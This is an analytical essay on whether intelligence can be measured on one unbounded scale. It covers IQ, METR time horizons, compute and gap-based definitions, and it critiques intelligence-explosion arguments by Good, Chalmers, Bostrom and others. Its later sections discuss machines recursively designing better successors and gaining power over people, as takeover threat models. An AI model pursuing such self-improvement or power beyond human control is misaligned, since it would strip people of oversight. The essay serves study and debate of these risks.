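In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that people already have the greatest possible capacity to understand. He calls them universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. A computer that can run any program can be surpassed only in speed and memory, not in what it can compute. Deutsch thinks explanation works the same way, so a machine could think faster than us or remember more, but it could not understand anything that we never could.

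People with much the same brains have gone from making stone tools to explaining how stars shine, which is good evidence that humans can understand a great deal. It doesn't prove that our understanding has no gaps, because someone who could never form a certain kind of idea might not notice it was missing. Deutsch compares belief in ideas that humans can't form to belief in the supernatural, but a limit on human brains would not require anything supernatural.

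Even if Deutsch is right about what people can understand, his claim allows them unlimited time and memory. A person reading a page a minute without sleep would take about 1.9 million years to finish an explanation a trillion pages long. A machine that could read it in an afternoon would be no better an explainer by Deutsch's standard, though most people would call it smarter than us. His claim is about what kinds of thing a mind can understand, so it sets no limit on most of what intelligence tests measure.

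### A density that grows without limit

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, proposes a number that can increase without bound:

intelligence density = log₂(number of independent outputs) / length of the system's description in bits

Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Density is log₂ of the number of independent outputs divided by the length of the system's description in bits. An electronic gate with two possible outputs and a 4-bit description has a density of log₂ 2 / 4, or 0.25. A table of single-digit multiplications has 81 entries and takes about 567 bits, so its density is 0.011. Adding roughly 100 bits of rules for carrying turns the table into a method for multiplying numbers of any length. The method's density is about 0.1 for two 10-digit numbers and about 1 for two 100-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as the numbers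 get longer.

Choi's measure, density, grows without limit for a program that adds numbers, a chess engine, a language model and a human brain as the set of problems grows. Each system's method stays the same, so this growth doesn't show whether a mind can improve forever. Choi uses it to separate systems that know a subject from those that have memorised answers. If the set of problems is fixed, density is finite and is highest for the system with the shortest description that produces all the outputs, so a logic gate scores higher than a brain.

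The definition also doesn't require the outputs to be correct. A program that repeats whatever someone types gives unrelated outputs to unrelated inputs. If its description took 20 bits, repeating two 100-digit numbers would give it a density of about 33, compared with 1 for the multiplication method.

Choi mentions a graded version that counts partly related outputs as only partly independent. Under this version, all the products of 100-digit numbers come from about 100 basic facts, so the density of any fixed method stops growing with the size of the problem.

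| Definition | Is there a maximum? | What reaches it? | Where are people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter's measure | Yes | AIXI | Unknown |
| Hibbard's levels | No | Nothing | Unknown |
| Prediction loss | Yes, for each source | A predictor that knows the true probabilities | Near the top for coins, behind AI for text |
| Optimisation power | Yes, for each finite set of options | Anyone who picks the best option | Depends on the set |
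| Bounded optimality | Yes, for each machine and environment | The best program for that machine | Unknown |
| Chollet's conversion rate | The idea implies one, but the formula does not | A learner that wastes no information | Near the top, in his reported view |
| Bennett's theory | Yes, for each body | A learner that always picks the weakest rule | Unknown |
| Deutsch's universal explainers | Yes | Any universal explainer | At the top |
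| Choi's density | Not if the problems can keep growing | Nothing | No limit, as with a program that adds |

### Could the limit be us?

Kelly argues that everything physical is finite, including temperature, space, time and speed, so intelligence must be finite too. He then asks what evidence we have that the limit isn't us. His conclusion that intelligence is finite is reasonable for any mind made of a finite amount of matter, if we measure intelligence on a scale where such a mind can't have an infinite score. But his examples don't support the idea that humans might be at that limit. The maximum speed, for example, is the speed of light, which is about 25 million times as fast as the fastest sprinter.

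The brain is also far below one physical limit on computing. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information at body temperature is about 3 × 10^(−21) joules, by a principle the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. The brain runs on about 20 watts, enough to erase almost 10^22 bits a second. If each of its 10^14 synapses passes on ten signals a second, it handles about 10^15 signals a second. Even if every signal erased 1,000 bits, the limit would be several thousand times higher. A machine near this limit would not necessarily be thousands of times more intelligent, since extra computing often brings diminishing gains. But the laws of physics don't appear to stop progress at the human level.

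Humans are already at or near the limit on some tasks. People can play noughts and crosses perfectly and predict a biased coin about as well as anything could. In chess, Go and text prediction, machines have surpassed people, so human performance is not the limit. Morning Coffee's *Will AIs Exceed Human Intelligence?* (2026), a blog post, calls it anthropocentric to expect AI to level off around human level. That is a fair suspicion, although people can believe something for a self-centred reason and still be right.

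Kelly could reply that these are separate skills, and people might still be at the limit of a more general ability, such as learning from little information. Chollet's reported view is the best version of this reply. To support it, someone would have to estimate the least information any learner could need for a range of tasks and compare that with how much people use. Tests that compare people with today's machines can only show which of the two needs less information.

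## Can we say how much smarter than humans a system is?

We can find out whether a person or a machine learns from less information just by comparing them, but we also need a unit to say that one is "ten times smarter". The best-known unit is the IQ point, but it works badly for machines because an IQ is a rank among people.

### What an IQ measures

Test designers give a new test to a sample of people and rank the results. They then convert each rank into the score it would have on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (SD, a measure of spread) of 15. Someone who beats 84% of the sample is one SD above the mean and gets 115. The designers choose the bell curve, so its shape is not a discovery about intelligence.

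| IQ | SDs above the mean | People at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

In a sample of 2,000 people, we would expect about three to reach an IQ of 145 and probably nobody to reach 160. An IQ of 200 should occur once in a population more than nine times as large as the world's, so no sample can show what such a person could do. Bostrom imagines an AI with an IQ of 6,455, which is about 424 standard deviations above the mean, a rank that one person in roughly 10^39,000 would hold. He argues that we would have no idea what such an AI could do, since it might be good at test questions and little else.

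"Twice as intelligent" has no meaning on the IQ scale because its zero is a convention. An IQ of 130 is 13% higher than an IQ of 115, but if we set the mean at 0 and the standard deviation at 1, the same two people score 2 and 1, a ratio of two. Both scales contain the same information.

An IQ also depends on who else takes the test. If half the population were machines that outscored every human, the smartest human would have an IQ of about 100 and the average human about 90, although no human had changed. The same answers can also earn a lower IQ when designers update a test for a new generation. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) reports in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* that raw scores have risen over the last century by the equivalent of 30 points in some cases. In those cases, an average person from a century ago would score about 70 by today's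 standards.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* also uses rarity as its unit, but applies it to tasks in 18 areas. In the original version of its scales, a tenth as many people succeed at each level as at the one below. When the researchers estimated the real ratios between levels, they got about 32 for tasks with a lot of material to get through, 5 for knowledge and close to 1 for comprehension. "Two levels above the average person" would therefore mean very different things in different areas.

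The estimates are also rough. The researchers asked language models to infer a whole group's success rate from a subgroup's, and on one set of school tests the models were wrong by 12 to 16 percentage points on average. With errors that large, we can't tell a task that one person in a hundred can do from one that only one in a thousand can. The scale also can't distinguish between tasks that nobody can do, because their rarity is infinite.

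### A hundred standard deviations

Hsu argues that variants already present in human genes could produce people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. He assumes that intelligence is affected by about 10,000 variants whose small effects add together. The number of favourable variants a person has would then have a standard deviation (SD) of roughly √10,000, or 100. He suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann might have been 6 SDs above the mean, with about 600 more favourable variants than average. Someone with nearly all 10,000 would be about 100 SDs above the mean, which corresponds to 1,600 under the IQ formula.

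This calculation leaves out how common the variants are. Hsu estimates that the rarer version of each, which usually lowers ability, has a frequency of 10–20%. At 10%, the average person has 1,000 harmful variants, with an SD of 30, so removing them all would raise ability by 33 SDs. At 20%, the gain is 50 SDs. It reaches 100 only if the harmful and favourable versions are equally common. But even 33 SDs is more than five times von Neumann's supposed lead.

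The assumption that effects add up is harder to check. Hsu has good evidence that it is approximately true among existing people. Relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share, and cattle breeders predict milk yields well by adding up small effects. He also points out that two rare variants seldom occur in the same person. If each occurs in 10% of people, only 1% have both, so interactions between them explain little of the variation we see.

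Nobody has ever been free of all the harmful variants, though, so none of this evidence comes from anywhere near the extreme. Suppose that favourable genes worth x SDs on Hsu's assumptions actually raise ability by

20 × (1 − e^(−x/20)) SDs

For x = 1 this gives 0.98, and for x = 3 it gives 2.8, so researchers studying ordinary people would see a nearly straight line. For x = 100 it gives 19.9, and it can never exceed 20.

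Hsu's best evidence that traits can move far beyond their original range comes from breeding. After more than 100 generations, strains of maize bred for high and low oil content differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. But a hen needs about a day to form an egg, so breeders can't expect another thirtyfold increase.

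Oil and eggs also have their own units, so a breeder can convert 32 SDs of oil into grams. Intelligence has no equivalent unit. Among real people, intelligence scores do predict achievement. Hsu cites a study in which children who scored in the top 1 in 10,000 at age 13 went on to earn more patents and academic posts than others in the top 1%. But we have no such results for anyone at 33 SDs, so Hsu's projection is a count of genetic variants expressed in a unit that no longer has meaning at that level.

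### Hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures them by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times human experts on each task to measure its length, then has AI agents attempt the same task. It fits an S-shaped curve to each model's successes and failures to find the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time.

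A model's time horizon is measured in hours of expert work, a unit with a true zero, so one model's horizon can be twice another's. This means that the tasks take a human expert twice as long. It doesn't mean that the model is twice as intelligent or that it works for that long, since AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The ratio also depends on the success rate we require. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the first published horizon estimates, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% success and 1 hour 3 minutes at 80%. Extending an S-shaped curve through those two points, with task length on a logarithmic scale, gives a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. That figure is unreliable, and METR does not report 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks. But it shows that a model may do half of the day-long tasks in a test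 and still be a poor choice for work in which every mistake is serious.

The ranking of two models can even depend on the success rate chosen. If one model has a time horizon of eight hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%, and another has six hours at 50% and two hours at 80%, the first ranks higher at 50% but lower at 80%.

The latest values are very uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took its figures from METR's data file in October 2026, lists 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50%, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. After a correction to the curve-fitting, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* warns against taking that estimate literally, because the tests include few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guesses. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, at 16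 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

A model's horizon can also get shorter when the model improves. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of AI progress, mentions this flaw in passing, and a simplified example with a straight line shows how it happens. Suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, 80% of two-hour tasks and 70% of four-hour tasks. Its success rate falls by 10 points each time the task length doubles, so it reaches 50% at 16 hours. Now suppose the model improves to 100% on one-hour tasks and stays the same on the others. The best-fitting line is now steeper and reaches 50% at about nine hours, so the model gets a shorter horizon even though it does at least as well at every task length. This is most likely to happen when the horizon is longer than most of the tasks, as it is for the strongest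 models.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so a single horizon can't summarise how a model compares with people overall. The experts start each task without background knowledge, as a newly hired contractor would, so someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

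Human completion times can't measure ability far above human level, because a task that no person can complete has no human completion time. If a system succeeds more than half the time on tasks of every length that people can manage, the curve never falls to 50% and the horizon is infinite. AI Futures Project expects this to happen eventually. An infinite horizon would mean only that human hours can't measure the system, not that it is infinitely intelligent, and two systems with infinite horizons could still differ enormously.

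### Amounts of compute and numbers of workers

Epoch AI's index measures models against each other instead of in human hours, so a gap of ten points has no meaning outside the index. Other researchers convert capability into something people can buy, such as effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If new software is three times as efficient, a model trained on it with 10 units of compute has the same effective compute as a model trained with 30 units on the old software.

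Ratios of effective compute are meaningful and useful for forecasting what an AI model will cost, but they don't measure how much more the model can do. Ruan and colleagues' results imply that multiplying compute by a hundred raises a model family's scores only about twice as much as multiplying it by ten. An ability also can't be converted into effective compute if no amount of old-style training would produce it. For example, no amount of text-only compute is equivalent to a model's ability to see.

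Labour is a more natural unit for an employer. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of a scenario called AI 2027, defines a superhuman coder partly by how much labour it could supply. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the system for every human researcher, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

Neither number measures how much faster the company's research would go. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes 100 times as fast, the whole project goes just under twice as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that making coding about 100 times as fast would make progress on AI software only about five times as fast, because researchers would still have to choose experiments and wait for the results. They estimate that a system vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task would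 make progress 2,000 times as fast, though they say these forecasts rely heavily on intuition. Even if the estimate is right, research going 2,000 times as fast would not mean that the system was 2,000 times as intelligent as a person.

Converting skill into a number of workers is harder still. Suppose each researcher in a group has a 1% chance of solving a problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is 63% with 100 researchers and 99% with 459. A system with a 99% chance is therefore equivalent to 459 researchers on this problem. If each researcher's chance were zero, no number of them would be equivalent to it. AI Futures Project also considers parallel workers a less natural unit than a researcher's "taste", meaning skill at choosing and interpreting experiments.

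Differences in output also grow with the length of the job. *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes a weak programmer whose plan has twice as many steps as necessary and who takes twice as long on each step, so the project takes four times as long. Differences in reliability also compound. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without error about 2.8 times as often as one who gets each step right 98% of the time. Over 500 steps, the ratio is about 160. The same small difference in skill can therefore make one worker almost any number of times better than another, depending on the length of the job.

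The effect of AI on human workers is also hard to measure. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that many developers now run several AI agents at once, which complicates any measure based on how long each task takes. If a developer runs three tasks side by side and each takes an hour, as it would have without AI, the developer gets three times as much done, but timing each task separately would show no benefit.

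### Multiples of the gap between people

Hsu's paper starts by quoting the physicist Enrico Fermi, who told his former student Herb Anderson that von Neumann was as much faster than Fermi as Fermi was than Anderson. The remark uses the gap between two people as a unit of measurement, and AI 2027 defines superintelligence in the same way. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition, an artificial superintelligence is "2x better" than the best human professional at every cognitive task, where 1x is the gap between the best professional and the median one.

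If an AI surpasses the best human researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median, how much better it is depends on the scale. Suppose the best researcher's work is worth 8 times the median researcher's. On an ordinary scale, the gap is 7, so the AI's work is worth 22 times the median, or 2.75 times the best. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a logarithmic scale for their AI researcher, which makes the gap three doublings. Twice that is six doublings, so the AI's work is worth 64 times the best. But they also describe the requirement as "2 doublings more" than the human gap, which would be five doublings, or 32 times the best. The two versions agree only if the best researcher's work is worth exactly four times the median.

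Once someone chooses a scale, the definition has a clear meaning, but we still can't say what a system that meets it would achieve. Suppose the best researcher is 3 SDs above the median and chooses experiments 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. An AI that leads the best researcher by twice as much as the best leads the median would be at 9 SDs. If value keeps multiplying by 3.7 every 3 SDs, the AI's experiments would be worth 3.7³, or about 50 times, as much as the median researcher's. Nobody has been 9 SDs above the median, so that multiplication is a guess, much like adding up genetic effects beyond the range of real people.

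The gap between the best person in a field and the average also grows as more people enter the field. If skill follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 people will typically be about 3.2 SDs above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Under the definition, the bar for superintelligence would rise from 9.7 SDs to 14.6 simply because the field had grown. Like Good's definition, this one is impossible to meet at noughts and crosses. The newer AI Futures Project definition avoids that problem by requiring the doubled gap only for "virtually all" cognitive tasks. The same forecast includes an easier milestone, a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which doesn't require measuring how far ahead the system is.

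*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) measures the gap in standard errors. For each family of tasks, it takes the AI's average lead over teams of experts and divides it by

SD of the lead from task to task / √(number of tasks)

An AI counts as superhuman if its lead is 2 or more standard errors. But this measures how sure we are that a difference exists, not how large it is. If an AI leads by 1 point on average with a standard deviation of 10, its lead is 0.5 standard errors after 25 tasks, 2 after 400 and 10 after 10,000, so testing the same AI for longer would make it look more superhuman.

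### How wide is the human range?

A definition based on gaps between humans works only if we know how large those gaps are. Yudkowsky and Bostrom draw the village idiot and Einstein almost next to each other on the scale of intelligence. But *The range of human intelligence*, from the research group AI Impacts, argues that the human range looks large compared with the space below it, at least for performance on tasks we care about.

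In chess, ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2,800 for a world champion, and programs took roughly forty years to go from 1,300 to 2,800. Go programs took about 25 years to cross most of the human range. A draughts program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, but none beat the second-highest-rated player ever until 1994. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were the largest group.

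We can't use these figures to compare the human range with the range below it, because that requires a scale with a true zero. Chess ratings, like IQs, don't have one. Years of AI progress do, but the number of years depends on how many people worked on the problem and how fast computers improved. AI Impacts also notes that its best examples are mostly board games.

AI Impacts argues that people could differ widely in ability even though their brains are nearly identical, because harmful mutations could make some brains much worse, just as breaking a random part can make a machine much worse. This undermines Bostrom's argument that people differ little in ability because their brains are similar. It also means we can learn little from a wide human range about how hard it would be to improve on the best human.

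Training also affects the range. A comment in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* points out that the median person a thousand years ago could not write or do arithmetic. The median rose because of schooling, not a change in the brain. The comment suggests comparing how quickly people and monkeys learn the same new task, so that both at least start from a similar point.

The threshold for superhuman ability depends heavily on which people we compare with the champion. Suppose the chess champion has a rating of 2,800 and the typical professional has 2,400. A system whose lead over the champion is twice the champion's lead over the professional needs a rating of 3,600. If we use a beginner rated 800 instead of the professional, the system needs 6,800, which may be impossible even with perfect play.

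Researchers have not agreed on which people to compare systems with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, while the 18-scale project uses the whole world's population. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) requires a superintelligence to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually all areas. A system could easily be superhuman by one of these standards and not by another. Goldfeder and colleagues object to tying benchmarks to people at all, because it may limit tests to things that people do. They prefer to measure how long a system takes to adapt to a new task. This measure also has a true zero, but someone would still have to choose the tasks.

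### Answers that depend on the purpose

Suppose an AI drafts a legal contract in six minutes for £1, and a lawyer takes an hour and charges £100. The AI makes a serious mistake in 2% of its contracts and the lawyer in 1%. The AI is 10 times as fast and costs a hundredth as much, but it makes serious mistakes twice as often. Each of these ratios is well defined, and which one matters depends on whether the client is in a hurry, short of money or likely to lose a lot if the contract is wrong.

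For an employer choosing between a person and a machine, ratios like these are enough. Time horizons are useful for tracking progress on similar software tasks, as long as people can still complete the tasks and the success rate is fixed. Effective compute is useful for budgeting, and progress multipliers for forecasting the pace of research. IQ is useful for comparing people with each other. A gap-based definition can set a threshold for a forecast if it specifies the people, the tasks and the scale, but we can't infer from it what will happen when a system crosses that threshold.

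None of these units can be converted into the others at a fixed rate, so we can't combine them into an overall figure for how much smarter a machine is. But to find out whether people could still outperform the machine at anything important, we only need to know which tasks people still do better, and checking for dominance shows this without any unit of intelligence.

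## Do arguments about superhuman AI need intelligence to be one unbounded quantity?

Most of the conclusions people draw when they warn about superhuman AI don't depend on intelligence being a quantity like height that could keep growing forever, although they often write as if it were. Some of the most memorable conclusions do depend on this, and the lack of a good unit for intelligence is a reason to dismiss those.

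### Good's argument

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a paragraph of his 1965 paper. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an explosion would follow and that human intelligence "would be left far behind".

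Good's definition requires a machine to surpass humans at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only one, the design of machines. A machine that was better than us at designing machines but bad at poetry could start the intelligence explosion he describes.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, explains why the first machine more intelligent than people could improve on itself. If a more intelligent designer can design more intelligent machines, this machine can design one more intelligent than any that people could design. People designed the first machine, so the new one would be more intelligent than its designer.

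This reasoning needs only an order, with no units or distances. But it uses the same order to rank designers and the things they design, so "more intelligent" has to mean "better at design" or something correlated with it. It also assumes that better machines are possible. If people could already build the best possible machine, no designer could improve on it.

Ordering minds by intelligence is not enough to show that machines would leave us *far* behind. Suppose the first machine is 10% better than us at design, the next is 5% better than the first, the next 2.5% better than that, and so on. Each machine is better than the last, but none is more than about 21% better than us.

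An earlier version, Good (1962), did put minds on a line. It starts with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a baby would cost many times as much, and a small percentage increase beyond that would reach "the baby Newton and better". Distances on this line measure cost, so we can't use them to work out how much more each machine could do.

### Chalmers's premises

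Chalmers uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. The first claim only requires that machines and humans can be ranked by intelligence, but the second also requires that the sizes of the differences between them can be compared.

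He bases the second claim on a proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough to multiply intelligence by 100. But "10% more intelligent" is meaningful only if intelligence is measured on a ratio scale.

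Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares an intelligence explosion to the first man-made nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, so their number kept growing. However, nobody knows what to count in a mind the way physicists count neutrons.

Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithm. Suppose a human scores 100 and each generation of machines scores 10% higher than the last, so the first two score 110 and 121. The machines reach 100 times the human's score in 49 generations. If we replace each score with its base-10 logarithm, the human scores 2 and the first two machines about 2.04 and 2.08. The same machines then take about 4,800 generations to reach 200, which is 100 times the human's score.

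Chalmers responds by allowing only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions. This doesn't help much, because we can judge intuitively that a chimpanzee is smarter than a mouse, but not whether it is twice as smart or a hundred times as smart.

His argument depends much less on intelligence having no ceiling. Proportionality only has to last until machines reach AI++, and he expects the laws of physics to impose limits eventually. He describes one case with no limit, in which each machine takes two years of its own time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. In calendar time, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, so infinitely many fit into four years, and intelligence passes every finite level. Chalmers says physics probably rules this out. Muehlhauser (2012) says that an explosion in Chalmers's sense requires only that a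 program improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans.

### Programming instead of intelligence

Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It assumes that we can create systems with more of some capacity G, such as programming ability, than we have, and that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. It also assumes that some capacity H that we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, must rise when G rises far enough. If all this is true and nothing interferes, both G and H will explode. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The singularity overview and framework* (2012) therefore calls the dispute over general intelligence a red herring.

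This version is much better because it doesn't require ranking all minds. The capacities need to correlate only among the kind of systems that designers go on to build, so squirrels and calculators can be exceptions. A system with a lot of G also doesn't need H itself, as long as it can build something that has H. For example, the people who built AlphaFold could not have predicted the same protein structures themselves.

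But Chalmers's formal proof still treats G as a scalar, giving every system a positive value and comparing ratios, so it would again fail if G were replaced by its logarithm. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* suggests that programming ability may also be several abilities, such as finding code that meets a specification and testing it efficiently.

We can avoid the ratios by saying in advance what the machines would have to achieve. Someone could claim that a series of machines, each a better designer than the last, would eventually include one that could design a working chip factory without human help. Whether that is true doesn't depend on how we number the machines. We would still need evidence about chip factories to support it, because a series can improve forever without ever including a machine that can design one.

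The proof also assumes that enough G will produce any level of H. That is impossible for a skill with a maximum, such as playing noughts and crosses. Chalmers allows a weaker version in which G and H only have to rise far beyond human levels. If H has to rise 100-fold, and that takes a 1,000-fold rise in G, 73 generations that each raise G by 10% are enough.

### Equations and growth rates

The computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014). He objects that Bostrom treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with "a well-defined, one-dimensional value". Bostrom writes equations for its growth, in which the rate of change is the design effort divided by the difficulty of gaining another unit of intelligence. Davis expects Bostrom to call this treatment of intelligence a simplification, but thinks important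 parts of the argument depend on it, such as the expectation that AI will pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence. Speed and memory are real quantities, but we don't know how they convert into intelligence.

MIRI replied in 2015 that Bostrom describes his equations as illustrations, says intelligence can't be infinite, and suggests representing a mind's abilities as a surface in many dimensions instead. MIRI prefers Chalmers's version of the argument, which uses programming ability. Davis is right that the equations need a unit, and without one they can't be used to forecast how long anything will take. But a machine could outperform people even if nobody could write an equation for its progress.

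Davis also says that a machine running ten times as fast only saves time, because a slower one could do the same work in ten times as long. MIRI answers that AI scientists thinking a million times as fast as people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. We can make this comparison without a scale of intelligence, because speed has its own units. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who finds the focus on intelligence unhelpful, agrees that simulating a larger, faster population of average humans would speed up scientific discovery. Even if no mind could be smarter than the smartest human, such a population could outperform us, at least in work that doesn't have to wait for slow experiments.

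In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the assumption that growth will then keep accelerating. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, and Thorstad reasonably asks what that could mean.

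His own evidence also depends on a choice of scale. He argues that exponential growth in computing power has produced at best linear gains in performance, citing Elo ratings in chess and Go, among other measures. But every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by 10. So when a player's rating rises linearly, those odds rise exponentially, and we can't tell from the ratings alone whether the rating or the odds measure intelligence.

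Thorstad has a stronger objection to Chalmers's evidence for proportionality. Chalmers says that Alan Turing had only a fairly small advantage in design capacity over an average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would design nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case, from a time when many easy discoveries remained. Many people may have been more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. We also can't call the difference in capacity small without a way to measure it. This leaves the proportionality thesis with little support, though it may still be true.

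### Betterness and strength

Robin Hanson makes a more basic objection in a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion". He imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to improve himself and the theory, and can soon improve everything. A hostile commenter on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, describes the idea as a single mechanism behind better cups of tea, better cars and better planets. No such mechanism exists, even though "better" is a meaningful word. Hanson thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion similarly mistake "intelligence" for a single mechanism.

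The objection is a good one, because having one word for many abilities doesn't show that anything improves them all. But there is evidence that some changes improve many mental abilities at once, which isn't true of tea and cars. For example, training a language model with more compute tends to raise its scores on many tests. Whether this extends to the abilities that matter most is an empirical question, and Chalmers treats it as one.

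The blogger Scott Alexander thinks the concept of intelligence only has to be as precise as most other concepts, which he describes as "bundles of useful correlations" in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He uses strength as an example. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother because he would beat her at lifting, wrestling and gripping. There may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, but that doesn't make strength meaningless. Strength would be a worthless concept only if arm strength, grip strength and winning fights were unrelated. Alexander compares the correlation between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, with the correlation between the grip strength of people's two hands. The first is 0.72 and the second is 0.76.

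Scott Alexander describes a "strength explosion" in which someone puts steroids in a box with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it and become stronger still. Nobody needs an exact measure of strength to understand this. He gives iodine supplements as a real example for intelligence, because people had to be clever enough to invent them and then gained a few IQ points. But iodine works by correcting a deficiency, so people who already have enough gain nothing from more. This feedback can therefore start without a precise scale, but it can also stop. Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea.

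### From intelligence to power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that the important question is about power. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they divide intelligence into capability and power, and deny that superintelligent AI would make human labour unnecessary. A summary of their essay adds that human power comes from using tools rather than from raw intelligence. In a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor says that even capable systems gain real-world power only through human and institutional choices. Davis makes a similar point about brain size. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, but Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison.

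Even if intelligence were a single quantity with no limit, a machine could have an enormous score and control nothing if nobody gave it money or equipment or acted on its advice. Likewise, proving that no such score exists would not show that machines can't become powerful.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agree with critics that intelligence isn't a simple scalar quantity. On the book's website, in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they also accept that progress can hit bottlenecks and that greater intelligence may not always mean greater power. But they argue that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a scalar either, and that a similar gap could open between AI and us.

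Stuart Russell gave Kelly much the same answer in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine might beat us on every relevant dimension, which would make it smarter even by Kelly's standards. But Russell doesn't think a machine has to do that to threaten us. He says chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than we do, so by Kelly's reasoning humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, yet this doesn't protect chimpanzees from us. The memory claim is doubtful, since trained people have matched the chimpanzee Ayumu, but the argument works equally well with a squirrel's memory for acorns.

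The comparison with chimpanzees shows that one species can have a decisive advantage over another without being better at everything, but it is weaker evidence that the advantage comes from individual intelligence. Our species is about 200,000 years old and had no writing for nearly all that time. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore attribute much of our power over chimpanzees to the tools and knowledge that people have accumulated. But if AI can use those tools and that knowledge too, this explanation doesn't imply that AI is harmless.

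### No scale, or a high ceiling

| Claim | If there is no single scale | If there is a ceiling well above us |
|---|---|---|
| A machine could beat people at every task where improvement is possible | Survives | Survives |
| Machines could repeatedly design better designers | Survives, if "better" means better at design | Survives until they reach the ceiling |
| A machine could gain power over people | Survives, but needs evidence about power | Survives, with the same need |
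| AI will pass the chimpanzee and the village idiot on its way to Einstein | Fails as a general rule | Unaffected |
| A machine could be as far above Einstein as Einstein is above a mouse | Has no definite meaning | Depends on how high the ceiling is |
| Intelligence could become infinite | Has no definite meaning | Fails |

Some recent forecasts don't rely on intelligence being measurable. The main claim of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) is that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. That claim requires a way to compare amounts of progress, which is difficult, but it doesn't require scoring intelligence on a single scale.

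A ceiling would undermine the other claims only if it were close to human level in the abilities they depend on. For example, if no machine could be much better than people at designing AI systems, machines could not improve far by redesigning themselves, even if they became vastly better than us at chess or protein folding. We could not tell from a limit on an overall score whether the limits on these particular abilities were close to human level.
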